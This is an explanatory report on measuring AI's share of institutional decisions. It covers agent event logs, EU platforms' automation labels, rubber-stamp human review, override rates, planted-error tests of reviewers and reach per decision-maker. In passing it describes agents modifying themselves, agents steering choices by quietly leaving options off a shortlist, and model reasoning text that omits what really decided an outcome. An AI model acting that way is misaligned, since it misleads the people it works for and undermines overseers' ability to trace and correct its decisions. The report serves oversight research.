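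The 88% probably overstates the AI's contribution. Investigators had opened some of the cases before the model scanned the claim, so its flag cannot have influenced the decision to open them. Khayatbashi and colleagues could detect this because the log recorded the order of events. Counting only the AI flags would have credited the model with work that people had already done.

It is also unclear how many of the 1,034 flags were correct. The model flagged 28% of the 3,743 claims, and the insurer's experts said they expected about that proportion to contain such parts. But on a test set in which about half the claims had them, the best version of the model found 81% of the real cases, and 81% of its flags were correct. It therefore wrongly flagged about 19% of the claims without such parts. If the same rates held in live use, 1,034 flags would mean there were about 520 real cases. The model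 would have found about 420 of them and raised more than 600 false alarms.

The insurer's earlier analysis had found that handlers catch 70% of these claim parts, which would be about 360 out of 520, but they flagged only 68. Either the live claims differed from the earlier sample or one of the estimates is wrong. The insurer accepted false alarms from the AI because missing a real case costs more, and it relied on investigators to filter them out. If flags are counted as decisions, the AI's share includes false alarms that nobody acts on.

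The filtering became the bottleneck. The insurer had enough investigators when handlers flagged 68 claims, since they pursued only the most important ones, but not enough for 1,034. The number of investigations barely rose with the extra flags, and the company concluded that it needed more investigators.

A fault in the message system recorded a few of the model's predictions more than once, so a raw count would have inflated the AI's share. OCEL 2.0 could not mark a claim note as out of date, so the researchers kept only the latest note from before the scan, which limits how fully anyone can trace a decision's inputs. Managers found the object-centric diagrams too complex to read. The researchers used them for the analysis but presented the results as ordinary maps with one case per claim.

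### Recording what AI agents do

The insurer's model did one fixed task, so a single type of event could describe its predictions. An AI agent may take different steps each time, and a log that records only "order completed" would omit every choice the agent made. Vu, Körner and colleagues (2026) designed a log for such agents in *Agent Behavior Mining*. They work at SAP, a business software company that owns a process mining product.

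Their log has an event for each user message, the start and finish of each agent task, each language model call, each tool use, and each handover between agents. An event can also include the model's name, the cost, any error, and the reasoning the model wrote before acting. The format follows XES without changing its structure, so existing process mining tools can read it.

The researchers tested it on an invented coffee shop whose four agents took orders, managed stock, made drinks and handled complaints. When a customer asks for an espresso for Max, the log records the message, the order agent starting work, a 0.7-second call to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and a tool that processes the order in 3.7 seconds. An analyst can trace the order from the customer's message to the tool that processed it.

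In a workshop, 18 practitioners, including consultants, software architects and process managers, produced 371 cases by interacting with the agents. The researchers had induced some of the failures. Conformance checking showed that the order agent sometimes omitted the step that calculates the total. The drinks agent sometimes skipped its estimate of the preparation time and then remade an item at a point where the specification did not call for remaking it. The agents also treated similar orders differently. In one group of cases, the drinks agent estimated the time 13 times and skipped the estimate 4 times. Running all 371 cases cost $9.82 in model fees, or less than 3 cents each.

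The skipped steps are informative because skipping a step can be a choice. An analyst can detect that choice only if the specification includes the step. If the specification hadn't included calculating a total, an order without one would have looked normal.

After an afternoon with the dashboards, 83% of the 18 practitioners said the log improved transparency at least moderately, and 72% found the insights helpful or very helpful. When asked which insights were most valuable, 78% chose the comparison of different routes through the process, 50% chose the agents' performance and 44% chose compliance. The study recorded opinions and did not measure whether anyone made better decisions or caught more errors. It also used only one invented business and one model, and failures that researchers plant may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary use.

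The coffee shop's log contains almost no human decisions apart from the customers' requests, so it cannot show how people and agents share work. Vu and colleagues propose combining their format with object-centric logs, which would put human tasks and agents' decisions in one record. Until then, a researcher who merges the two kinds of log should allow for their different levels of detail. A refund may produce a dozen events when an agent handles it but only a single line when a clerk does.

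Other researchers want the records to cover permissions as well as activity. *Agentic Business Process Management* (2026), a research manifesto, treats people and software agents as the same kind of actor, each with explicit rules for what it may do. An organisation that logged people and agents this way could compare them directly. The researchers also expect agents to modify themselves. If they do, the log would have to record changes to an agent as carefully as its actions.

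Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose in *From Event Logs to Governed Action* that every recommendation from an agent include its predicted consequences, the strength of the evidence, the conditions under which the agent has authority to act, and an audit trail. The agent could also ask for approval, wait for more evidence or refuse. The most useful entry for measuring control would be the one naming the human or organisational authority that allowed the action. Nobody has yet built the full system, and even with such a record, the named authority can be a person who approves everything.

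### Decisions that leave no event

Yang and colleagues describe event logs as incomplete records, shaped by software settings, workers' shortcuts and the incentives of the people who produce them. Some of the most important decisions may not be logged.

A log can miss decisions made through default settings. Suppose an insurer's software automatically pays every claim under $500. The log shows thousands of payments by the software, but the decision was to set the limit at $500, and somebody may have made it years ago in a system that kept no record. The same problem arises when an AI's proposal stands unless people object, because the log has no entry whether a reviewer agreed or never looked.

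Logs can also miss real supervision, because a person who watches an AI and sees nothing wrong leaves no record. According to Anthropic, new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions' experience do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users, which suggests that many of them are watching. A count of approvals would miss this and suggest that they had given up some control.

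A log can also fail to record agenda control. If an agent shortlists three suppliers and leaves out a fourth, the log shows a human choice among three. An organisation could reduce this problem by recording everything the agent searched as well as its shortlist. It would still not learn how the fourth supplier would have performed, because a log contains outcomes only for the options somebody chose.

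Staff may use AI in ways the log doesn't record. If a claim handler pastes a file into a chatbot on a personal phone and copies out the answer, the log will show a human decision. Chan and colleagues recommend surveys to estimate how AI enters high-stakes decisions, and an anonymous survey could roughly correct the log. If 40% of decisions are labelled human and staff say they consult a chatbot on a quarter of them, 10% of all decisions should be relabelled as mixed, which would raise the upper end of the AI's share by 10 percentage points. Staff who are breaking a rule may under-report even anonymously, so the correction is probably too small.

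A person and an agent can share a login. Bala and colleagues identified bots from the software platform's account information. That method works for a bot with its own account but misses an agent that works under a developer's name. A pace no person could match, such as forty careful changes in ten minutes, might reveal the agent. Giving every agent its own credentials would be more reliable, and would also let the organisation withdraw an agent's access without locking out its user.

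Vu and colleagues note that some models produce no reasoning text and others provide it only under certain settings, so an analyst may see that an agent departed from the procedure but not why. Even a complete log of an agent's reasoning may be misleading, because the text may omit what changed the answer. For example, a lender's model might attribute a refusal to the applicant's uneven income when the postcode decided the outcome. The lender could check by rerunning the application with a different postcode but otherwise identical details, provided it had kept the inputs and the version of the model it used.

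## How far can published decision records be trusted?

An organisation's logs are usually private, so outsiders have to rely on what it publishes to learn how much its AI decides. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to publish a great deal. A platform that removes a post, hides a product listing or suspends an account must give the affected user a *statement of reasons*. It must also send each statement, without personal data, to the Transparency Database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023.

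Two required fields on the form concern automation. One records, as yes or no, whether software detected the content. The other records whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. The European Commission's *API and Schema*, a technical guide for platforms, lists these three options without defining them. A platform could choose "partially" both when a moderator studies a post that software has flagged and when a moderator approves 600 removals with one click.

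The home page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* lists 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over six months, or about 21 million a day. The platforms labelled 43% of these decisions fully automated. That figure may mostly reflect one company's labels, because *dsa statements of reasons*, a post on a personal data blog, attributes the large majority of all statements to Google Shopping. If one company files 60% of the statements, it could change the fully automated share by up to 60 percentage points by changing its label.

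Figures for single platforms are more useful. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) analysed 630 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU filed in the second half of 2025.

| Platform | Statements filed | How it labelled its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 184.1 million | None fully automated |
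| TikTok | 169.3 million | 91% fully automated |
| Pinterest | 169.1 million | 99% partially automated |
| Instagram | 53.2 million | None fully automated |
| X | 0.2 million | Almost none automated |

YouTube filed another 51.9 million, Snapchat 2.5 million and LinkedIn 0.2 million.

The platforms may really work this differently, or they may fill in the form differently. If Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, relabelled all its statements as fully automated without changing how it judged posts, the combined share for the eight platforms would rise by 38 percentage points. If Pinterest did the same with its partially automated decisions, the share would rise by another 27 points.

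### Two accounts of the same decisions

The DSA also requires platforms to publish transparency reports, which give totals for a whole period. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) compares these reports with the database's records from its first 100 days, 25 September 2023 to 2 January 2024. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) reviews the results of this and other early studies. Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their reports but recorded no fully automated decisions in the database. X reported some automation but recorded no automated decisions in the database.

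Later filings have not resolved these contradictions. Between July and October 2024, X still labelled 99% of its decisions purely manual. Yet it reported acting on the same day the content appeared, mostly against synthetic media such as deepfakes, which are hard for people to identify in large numbers. In the second half of 2025, X still reported almost no automation, and Facebook and Instagram still reported no fully automated decisions.

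Part of Meta's mismatch may come from how it defines automation. When Trujillo and colleagues combined fully and partially automated decisions, Facebook's database entries roughly matched its report. Meta may therefore be labelling decisions "partially automated" in the database that it counts as automated in its reports. The same comparison shows a very large gap for Pinterest, which is puzzling because Pinterest had labelled 99% of its decisions partially automated, and the combined category should have included them.

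The number of decisions can differ even more than the labels. For actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own terms, Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest gave similar totals in the database and in their own reports. Snapchat filed 690,000 statements but reported 19.8 million actions. YouTube, excluding advertisements, filed 170,000 and reported 30 million. X filed none and reported 20.9 million, so its database entries cover only about 1% of the moderation it describes elsewhere.

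The reports are not reliable enough to correct the database. Snapchat filed almost 1.8 million statements about actions that followed users' notices of illegal content, but reported only 2,961 such actions. YouTube's report gives the recall of its automated moderation, meaning the share of rule-breaking items it catches, as 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements. Either YouTube's software misses nearly everything users post against the rules, or the company calculated the two figures differently.

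### What the election records could not show

Even accurate records may be too vague to show how a platform behaved. In *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025) examined 1.58 billion statements that the eight platforms filed from March to October 2024, around the European Parliament election of 6–9 June. They looked for changes in the daily number of statements and in the delay between a post and its moderation. They also compared days with unusual spikes to the days around them.

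The researchers found no clear shift around the election. They could link only one spike to it, in September, when LinkedIn acted against comments posted about 45 days earlier. They could make that link only because LinkedIn had chosen the specific category for harm to elections and civic debate. When TikTok suspended large numbers of accounts on 10 May, it gave such general reasons that the researchers could not tell whether the election had played any part.

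*When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) extended the study into a fuller audit of the same statements. It measured trends before the election, between the election and the July vote for the Commission's president, and after that vote. Most platforms' filings grew only slightly faster between the two votes, which is surprising because the platforms described special election measures in their own risk assessments. The database does not show whether the platforms changed little in practice or took steps that produce no statements, such as closer monitoring.

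The audit also found that average use of one catch-all category barely changed between the first 100 days of the database and the last 100 days of the study, from 43% to 41%. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn never filled in any optional field. On 10 May 2024, TikTok filed about 12,000 statements in which the moderation date was earlier than the publication date. These made up only 0.1% of that day's filings, but a simple comparison of dates would have caught them.

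Some of the vagueness comes from the form itself. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) estimated that more than 99.8% of statements cited a breach of the platform's own terms rather than a law. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, point out that anything a platform's terms prohibit is also a breach of those terms. A platform that chooses the catch-all category therefore gives a true answer, even when a more specific one exists. "Partially automated" is similarly broad, since it applies to almost any decision that involves both people and software.

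### Two ways to check the database

Tessa, Amram and colleagues propose two checks. One compares the database with a platform's transparency report. A program takes a total from the report, such as the number of comments removed for hate speech in one month, counts the matching statements in the database and flags any difference. This used to be slow work because platforms published their figures in PDFs and charts. Since July 2025 they have had to use standard templates, which allowed Trujillo and colleagues to compare the two sources by program. They found substantial inconsistencies at all eight platforms they checked.

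This check can show that a platform's database entries and its report disagree, but not which is wrong or whether the platform merely used different cut-off dates. It also misses any action the platform left out of both and any mistake it repeated in both. For example, the totals would match if moderators approved everything the software proposed and the platform called these decisions "not automated" in both the database and the report.

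The other check compares the database with the platform's underlying data, which regulators and approved researchers can request under Article 40 of the DSA. An auditor would collect everything the platform moderated in a certain period and use AI to classify the violations. The auditor would then reconstruct the statements the platform should have filed and compare them with those it filed. This could reveal missing statements, false dates and misdescribed violations.

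An AI audit would be less useful for measuring automation. AI can judge whether a deleted post was hateful, but not whether a person decided to delete it. The auditor would also need the platform's internal log of what the software proposed and who reviewed it. The platform controls that log too, so it could omit or alter entries before sharing the log. Researchers also have trouble getting data, because the eligibility rules are narrow and platforms have tended to reply slowly and vaguely.

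### What a record must contain

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) sets a general standard for decision records. A record is sufficient if it is true and if someone who has only the record and the items it cites can explain the decision, see the limits of what it establishes, work through it again, and challenge it. If part of the decision, such as a reviewer's judgement, cannot be repeated, the record must make that clear. Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses, including what material the decision rested on, who or what decided, and which rule applied and how.

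The Transparency Database's form allows full answers to four of the ten questions and partial answers to two. It has no field for why the matter was in doubt, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone could repeat the decision, or how to challenge it. The statement that the platform sends to users should include information about appeals, but the public version omits it.

Brandes then graded 25 real statements from 25 platforms, most of them from 2 November 2026. All 25 fully answered the question of who or what decided, but a full answer required only the platform's name and its automation label. Brandes had first graded this part of the form as partial because it does not name the role or body that decided, then raised the grade to match the standard Brandes had set in an earlier record format. The partial grade is more appropriate for an outsider who wants to know whether a person's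 judgement could have changed the result.

Eighteen of the 25 statements had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts of the case. Another admitted that its staff did not know when the content was posted and had entered the decision date instead so that the upload would work.

A language model graded the statements. A separate AI agent reviewed the grades and Brandes checked them all, but no independent person repeated the coding. The finding that none of the statements said how to challenge the decision is fairly reliable, because a keyword search agreed with nearly all the grades it could test. The count of 18 unexplained decisions is less certain, because the model adopted a stricter reading of the rules during the coding, and applying that reading raises the count to 24. The sample is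 also tiny compared with the 4.7 billion statements the database listed in mid-November, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

A complete record can still be false. Brandes wrote a fictional record of a disputed decision, then altered it so that the decision appeared unanimous. The false version passed all four of Brandes's automatic checks. Only a record that the decision-maker did not write, such as a separate log of the original votes, could have exposed it. In a survey of 100 practitioners that Brandes cites, some described colleagues adjusting or falsifying records, and one account involved changing them in bulk before an audit and back afterwards.

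### What a comparable AI share would require

To compare AI shares across institutions, regulators would need to define the automation labels by checkable facts, such as whether a person opened the item before the restriction took effect and whether that person had the power to reject the software's proposal. Two platforms with the same procedure would then have to choose the same label. Ranucci and colleagues recommend different forms for different kinds of service, which would probably make the stated reasons more precise, but the questions about automation would still have to be the same on every form.

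The record should also separate what the AI proposed from the decision to adopt it. In Brandes's format, a model's output is part of the evidence, and another entry records who or what adopted it and under which rule. If both entries had exact times, an outsider could tell if one reviewer had adopted 600 proposals in an hour. The Transparency Database records only the date a restriction begins.

Institutions would also have to report decisions not to act. The DSA requires statements of reasons only for restrictions. Suppose software screens a million posts, clears 990,000 without human review and sends the other 10,000 to moderators, who remove 4,000. The database would contain 4,000 human decisions and show an AI share of zero, although software alone had settled 99% of the cases. A lender that published only its refusals would create the same problem.

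They would also need a common way to count. Pinterest filed about two statements per monthly user in the second half of 2025, while X filed one for roughly every 300 users. A platform that bans an advertiser and removes 10,000 of its ads has the same problem as the lender whose one meeting covered 600 loans. Linking each statement to its decision would solve it in the same way.

Automatic validation could reject impossible dates and missing answers before publication, but somebody outside the institution would still have to test whether the answers were true. An auditor could check 400 random statements labelled "not automated" against the internal log. If the log showed that nobody had opened the item in 100 of those cases, about a quarter of all such labels would be wrong, give or take four percentage points. The auditor would also need to check that entries in the log had matching statements,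 because a sample of published statements would miss any the institution never filed.

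## When a person signs off, who decided?

A platform's moderator can open a post, glance at it and click "confirm" without any real chance of reaching a different answer. The platform's internal log can still record that the moderator opened the post before the platform removed it. To find out whether the moderator made the decision, an auditor has to work out what would have happened if the moderator had disagreed.

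A reviewer who signs off on an AI's output has made the decision only if a different judgment would have changed the outcome and the reviewer had the time, information and standing to reach one. Otherwise, the reviewer has only ratified the output.

Australia's home-care assessors fail on the first question because their opinion can't change the funding level once they have entered their answers. Members of the automated lender's committee can strike an application off the list, but they fail on the second question because six seconds is too little time to find a reason to. Reviewers also need enough standing to disagree with the software. A trainee with the whole file and an afternoon to read it still can't judge freely if a manager holds every disagreement against her.

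Since agreement alone proves nothing either way, somebody has to find out how the reviewer behaves when the output is wrong.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

Reviews that take almost no time are older than modern AI. In 2023, a joint investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Software checked the diagnosis on each claim against a list of those for which Cigna considered the test or treatment necessary. If the diagnosis wasn't listed, a doctor signed the refusal in a batch, without opening the patient's file.

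One of the refused claims was for a $350 blood test that had found a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no earlier record of a deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that 5% of patients would appeal, so appeals could reveal only a small share of any errors.

Cigna replied that the report was full of errors. It said the process only matched codes, without algorithms or AI, and covered about 50 low-cost procedures. The company said it paid 94% of these claims automatically, and that the rest had no effect on care because the review took place after treatment. It added that doctors could resubmit a claim with a corrected code and that most patients would owe nothing extra.

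The courts have not settled the dispute. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports an early ruling partly in the company's favour. *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp 2026.08.24 JOINT STIPULATION* (2026), a court filing, states that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that the two sides were still exchanging evidence.

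Cigna's reply mostly defends the list of codes, which may well be right in most cases. Cigna also says that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match. But Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews those claims. If the reported times are accurate, the doctors had the authority and training to reject a refusal but lacked the information that could have given them a reason to.

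People did make decisions elsewhere in the company. In 2014, Cigna officials considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. They estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, and they added it. If they had decided against it, Cigna would have kept paying the claims.

### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have tried to say what it takes for people to control a system when nobody judges each case. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, which starts from the debate about autonomous weapons, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that having a person "in the loop" isn't enough, since that person may do no more than press a button when a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

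*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, and continues to do so when circumstances change. Software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies failed to do this. It was very accurate, but only because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It was tracking the snow rather than the animal, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

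The lender could have the same problem. The committee wants to refuse people who are unlikely to repay. A model that refuses people with uneven payslips will give the same decision as the committee for most applicants, but it will also refuse fruit pickers who earn enough each summer to repay.

*Tracing* means being able to follow an outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and use. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible for it because they chose to drink before driving. Similarly, someone who acted long before a bad automated decision can be responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that users have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check possible.

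A system can track the reasons of lawmakers or its designers rather than those of its operator. Cigna's process could therefore have been under human control even if no doctor judged any claim, because the refusals trace back to the officials who wrote the list. But the process tracked their reasons imperfectly. If the aim was to refuse unnecessary tests, the software should not have rejected one that found a deficiency.

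These conditions help to locate control, but they don't measure it, and an institution that relies on reviewers needs something it can count. People can disagree about whose reasons are relevant, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open how reliably a system must respond to them. Liu and Xu (2025) note in *Human-controllable AI* that "meaningful human control" still has no universally accepted definition.

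### Two offices with the same override rate

The obvious measure is the *override rate*, the share of AI outputs that human reviewers change or reject. It is easy to calculate from a log, but good and bad reviewing can produce the same rate.

Suppose two benefits offices use the same AI to accept or refuse claims. Each office handles 10,000 cases. In each, the AI gets 200 cases wrong and the reviewers override 100 of its decisions.

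| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 40 of 200 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Right outputs overridden | 60 of 9,800 (0.6%) | None |
| Wrong decisions after review | 220 | 100 |

The second office's reviewers halve the number of mistakes. The first office's reviewers correct 40 mistakes but add 60, so the office makes 20 more than it would if nobody checked the AI.

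Changes in the override rate are just as ambiguous. If a better AI made only 50 errors and the second office still caught half of them, the office's override rate would drop from 1% to 0.25%. A manager might conclude that the reviewers had stopped paying attention. Setting a minimum rate would make matters worse, because staff could reach it by overriding cases at random.

An institution should instead report the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override, which measures how many errors they catch, and the share of right outputs that they override, which measures the harm they do. It should also report review time, preferably as the median and the share of cases that took less time than it takes to read the file, because an average can mislead. If a reviewer spends an hour on each of ten cases and one second on each of 990 others, the average is 37 seconds, although almost nobody got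 a proper review. Even a long review time doesn't prove that the reviewer made a judgement, though a very short one can rule it out.

### Child-welfare staff who saw the wrong scores

Calculating the first two measures requires knowing which outputs were wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made this possible for some decisions about children. Call workers there decide whether to investigate reports of neglect or abuse. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records. It marks the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and a worker who wants to close one needs a supervisor's approval.

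The county later discovered that a fault had fed the tool incorrect data, such as zeros in place of a family's real history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. The data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced.

Staff investigated 66% of all the cases that the tool marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They were therefore somewhat better than chance at choosing which marks to ignore, but they still investigated most of the mistaken ones. Some of those families may have needed an investigation for reasons the score did not cover.

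The workers were much better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since the county later provided services in more than half of the investigated cases that had been scored too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

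The workers had heard the call and could look up the correct records, so they could form their own view of a case and act on it, probably without having to spot the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that these workers had learned the job before the tool existed. People who had only ever worked with a score might do worse. The study used past decisions, so it could not test which of these conditions made the difference. It also defines an "error" as a score that differs from what the model should have calculated, and even a correctly calculated score can be wrong about a family.

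### Professionals who often ignored the AI

A more recent experiment had less encouraging results. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Each professional chose repeatedly between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people whom the researchers had already tested in a laboratory, by having them add up numbers or decide how much of a loan to repay. So the researchers knew how well each choice would turn out.

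Some of the professionals worked without AI. Others saw recommendations from either a generic AI, which the researchers had trained for accuracy and which favoured men and Germans, or a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality.

Even when the AI's recommendation was at its strongest, the professionals followed it only 55% of the time. With two applicants to choose from, someone who ignored the AI would agree with it about half the time. Overriding the AI 45% of the time didn't lead to better choices, even though it looks like vigorous oversight. Bankers who worked alone chose borrowers who repaid an average of 109 points on a loan of 100, no better than if they had picked at random. With the generic AI's help, the average was 110. If they had followed its advice every time, the average would have been 120.

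These professionals had real authority by the counterfactual test, since their judgement settled the outcome. They just didn't use it well.

The reviewers also failed to filter out discrimination. They followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, and with the generic one they chose fewer Italians. With the fair AI, their own preferences still affected whom they chose. The researchers had told the reviewers how their AI worked, yet those who used the fair AI did not rate it as fairer. Reviewers who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it, so asking reviewers how much they rely on an AI is a poor substitute for measuring it. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

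The task was artificial. Predicting how many sums a stranger will complete draws on little of what a recruiter knows, and unlike Allegheny County's workers, the participants had no file to consult. That difference may explain much of the gap between the two studies.

Many professionals now review whole documents that a language model has written, instead of scores. Even the label on a document can affect how carefully they read it, as in the "AI employee" experiment with managers. An office therefore has to test its own reviewers, because it can't assume they will catch as many errors as reviewers elsewhere.

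### Planting known errors

An institution can test reviewers by re-examining a random sample of the outputs they accepted. This is slow when errors are rare. In the first benefits office, 160 of the 9,900 accepted outputs (1.6%) were wrong. An expert who rechecked 500 accepted outputs at ten minutes each would work for 83 hours and find about eight errors.

Airports use a quicker method, called threat image projection. Software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener raises the alarm, the software displays a message that the threat was artificial. If the screener misses it, the software notifies them and records the miss. Managers can then estimate how many threats each screener catches without waiting for real ones.

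The first office could do the same by adding 100 cases with known errors to its ordinary work. If the reviewers caught 20 of them, the office would estimate that they catch 20% of errors, give or take eight percentage points. It could then estimate the number of real errors by rechecking the 100 overrides, which would show that 40 had corrected a mistake. If those 40 are 20% of the total, the AI made about 200 errors and 160 got through. Allowing for chance, the total could be anywhere from about 140 to 330.

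This calculation works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If they were easier to spot and the reviewers caught 50 out of 100, the office would conclude that the AI had made only 80 errors and that 40 had got through, when the true figure was 160. Past mistakes uncovered by appeals would make more realistic tests than invented ones, although appeals uncover only some kinds of mistake.

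Reviewing 100 test cases adds only 1% to the workload. Preparing them takes more work, because someone has to write a believable file and establish the right answer. The software must also stop a planted error from turning into a real decision if the reviewer misses it. The test may be unacceptable for some work. De-Arteaga and colleagues remark that it would be unethical to run a randomised trial of what they studied, which would mean deliberately showing staff false scores for real children. An agency could use fictional families instead, but a telephone call is much harder to fake than a form.

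Staff adapt to these tests. Screeners who see the same few artificial guns can learn to recognise the pictures, and office reviewers might notice that test files never contain a spelling mistake. Reviewers may also start to reject more outputs, whether correct or not. If the first office's reviewers rejected another 10% of outputs at random, they would catch about 16 more real errors but overturn more than 970 correct decisions. The office should therefore always publish the share of correct outputs that reviewers override next to the share of errors they catch.

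Planted errors can also keep reviewers alert. People who search images for rare targets miss a larger share of them than people who search for common ones, partly because they stop expecting to find anything, and planting errors makes errors more common. But the measured catch rate then applies only while the tests continue. If an office plants errors for one week a year, and announces it, the results will show only how its staff perform in that week.

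### Should the law rely on reviewers at all?

Most rules on human oversight require no such evidence. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restricted decisions made by software alone, some required that officials be able to override the software, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that these policies assume people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes, and that nearly all the research contradicts this assumption.

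Police in London who used live facial recognition believed its matches about three times as often as the matches were correct. American judges often overrode risk scores, but typically to jail people whom the tool had recommended for release. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces excessive deference to software but doesn't eliminate it. Green thinks the task itself is part of the problem, since agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge when it is wrong.

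Green also objects that weak oversight does harm by making bad tools look safe. If an agency trusts an algorithm only if people will often overrule it, the agency should fix the algorithm or stop using it. When the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the challenge to COMPAS, it upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the risk score. Green points out that a risk score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that never changes any serves no purpose.

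Reviewers can also end up with the blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Tracing helps here because it directs attention to the people who set up the system as well as the person who acted on its output.

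The reply to Green is that review can work if an institution designs it well and tests it. Allegheny County's workers, who had independent information, relevant experience and the power to disagree, corrected many bad scores. Green accepts that better designs may help but leaves open how much. One promising method is to have reviewers record a preliminary decision before they see the AI's. RAND's Benjamin Boudreaux similarly writes down his ideas before consulting a model, because he fears accepting whatever it offers.

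Recording reviewers' first judgements would also help to measure control. Suppose reviewers initially disagree with the AI in 300 cases, then switch to its answer in 270 and keep their own answer in 30. The AI has changed 270 outcomes, but an ordinary log would contain only the 30 overrides. Switching isn't always a failure, because the AI's answer may reflect something important that they missed, so the office would still need to check which answers were right. This method takes more time, but an office could use it on a random sample of cases.

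Some of Green's concerns would remain even if reviewers did their job better. A reviewer can correct a mistaken face match but can't decide whether a city should scan its residents' faces at all. Green therefore proposes that an agency justify its use of an algorithm for high-stakes decisions in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the plan before the agency could start.

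Green's testing requirement is close to what defenders of human review should want anyway. It differs from most current rules mainly in who has to produce the evidence, and when. The first benefits office can currently point to its reviewers as a safeguard until somebody proves otherwise. Under Green's proposal, it would have to test them first, and it would discover that it made fewer mistakes without them.

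## What does an institution's reach per human decision-maker show?

*Reach per decision-maker* is a measure of an institution's outward effect divided by its number of human decision-makers. An office can test whether its reviewers make real judgements by planting errors among their cases. Outsiders can't do that, but they can often find out how much an institution does and roughly how many people work there. The measure is crude, but those two published numbers can be enough to show that people could not have judged most of the cases.

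Suppose an insurer issues 1 million decisions a year, and 500 people can change them. Its reach is 2,000 decisions per person. The insurer then automates its claims work and grows, until it issues 3 million decisions a year and only 20 people can change them. Its reach is now 150,000 decisions per person, which is 75 times as high, because there are three times as many decisions and one twenty-fifth as many people.

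A full-time employee works about 1,800 hours a year. If employees did nothing but judge claims, each of the original 500 could spend 54 minutes per claim, and each of the remaining 20 could spend 43 seconds.

The ratio therefore limits the share of decisions that people can properly review. If a person works *H* hours a year, a proper review takes *t* hours and the reach is *R*, that share is at most *H*/(*tR*), or 100% if *H*/(*tR*) is above 1. With a 15-minute review, *H*/(*tR*) was 3.6 before the automation, so the staff had more than enough time to review every decision. It is now 0.048, so at least 95% of decisions go out without a proper review, however conscientious the 20 people are.

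The 43 seconds is an average, and the 20 people would be unwise to spread their time evenly. They could pick out the most difficult 1% of claims and spend 72 minutes on each. If 2.9 million of the decisions were small payments that nobody would dispute, they could spend almost 22 minutes on each of the other 100,000. They could also skip individual claims and spend the year writing and testing the rules, which would affect all 3 million.

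A low reach doesn't prove that anyone uses the available time. The automated lender has five committee members and 30,000 applications a year, so its reach is only 6,000. Working full time, the committee could give each application 18 minutes of one member's attention, but it meets weekly and spends six seconds on each. A researcher who knows how long people spend on decisions should divide by those hours instead of by the number of people.

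### Choosing what to count

The best measure of outward effect depends on what the institution does.

| Institution | Outward effect | People to count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer or lender | Decisions on claims or applications | Staff and contractors who can change a decision or the rule behind it | A $50 refusal counts as much as a $50,000 one |
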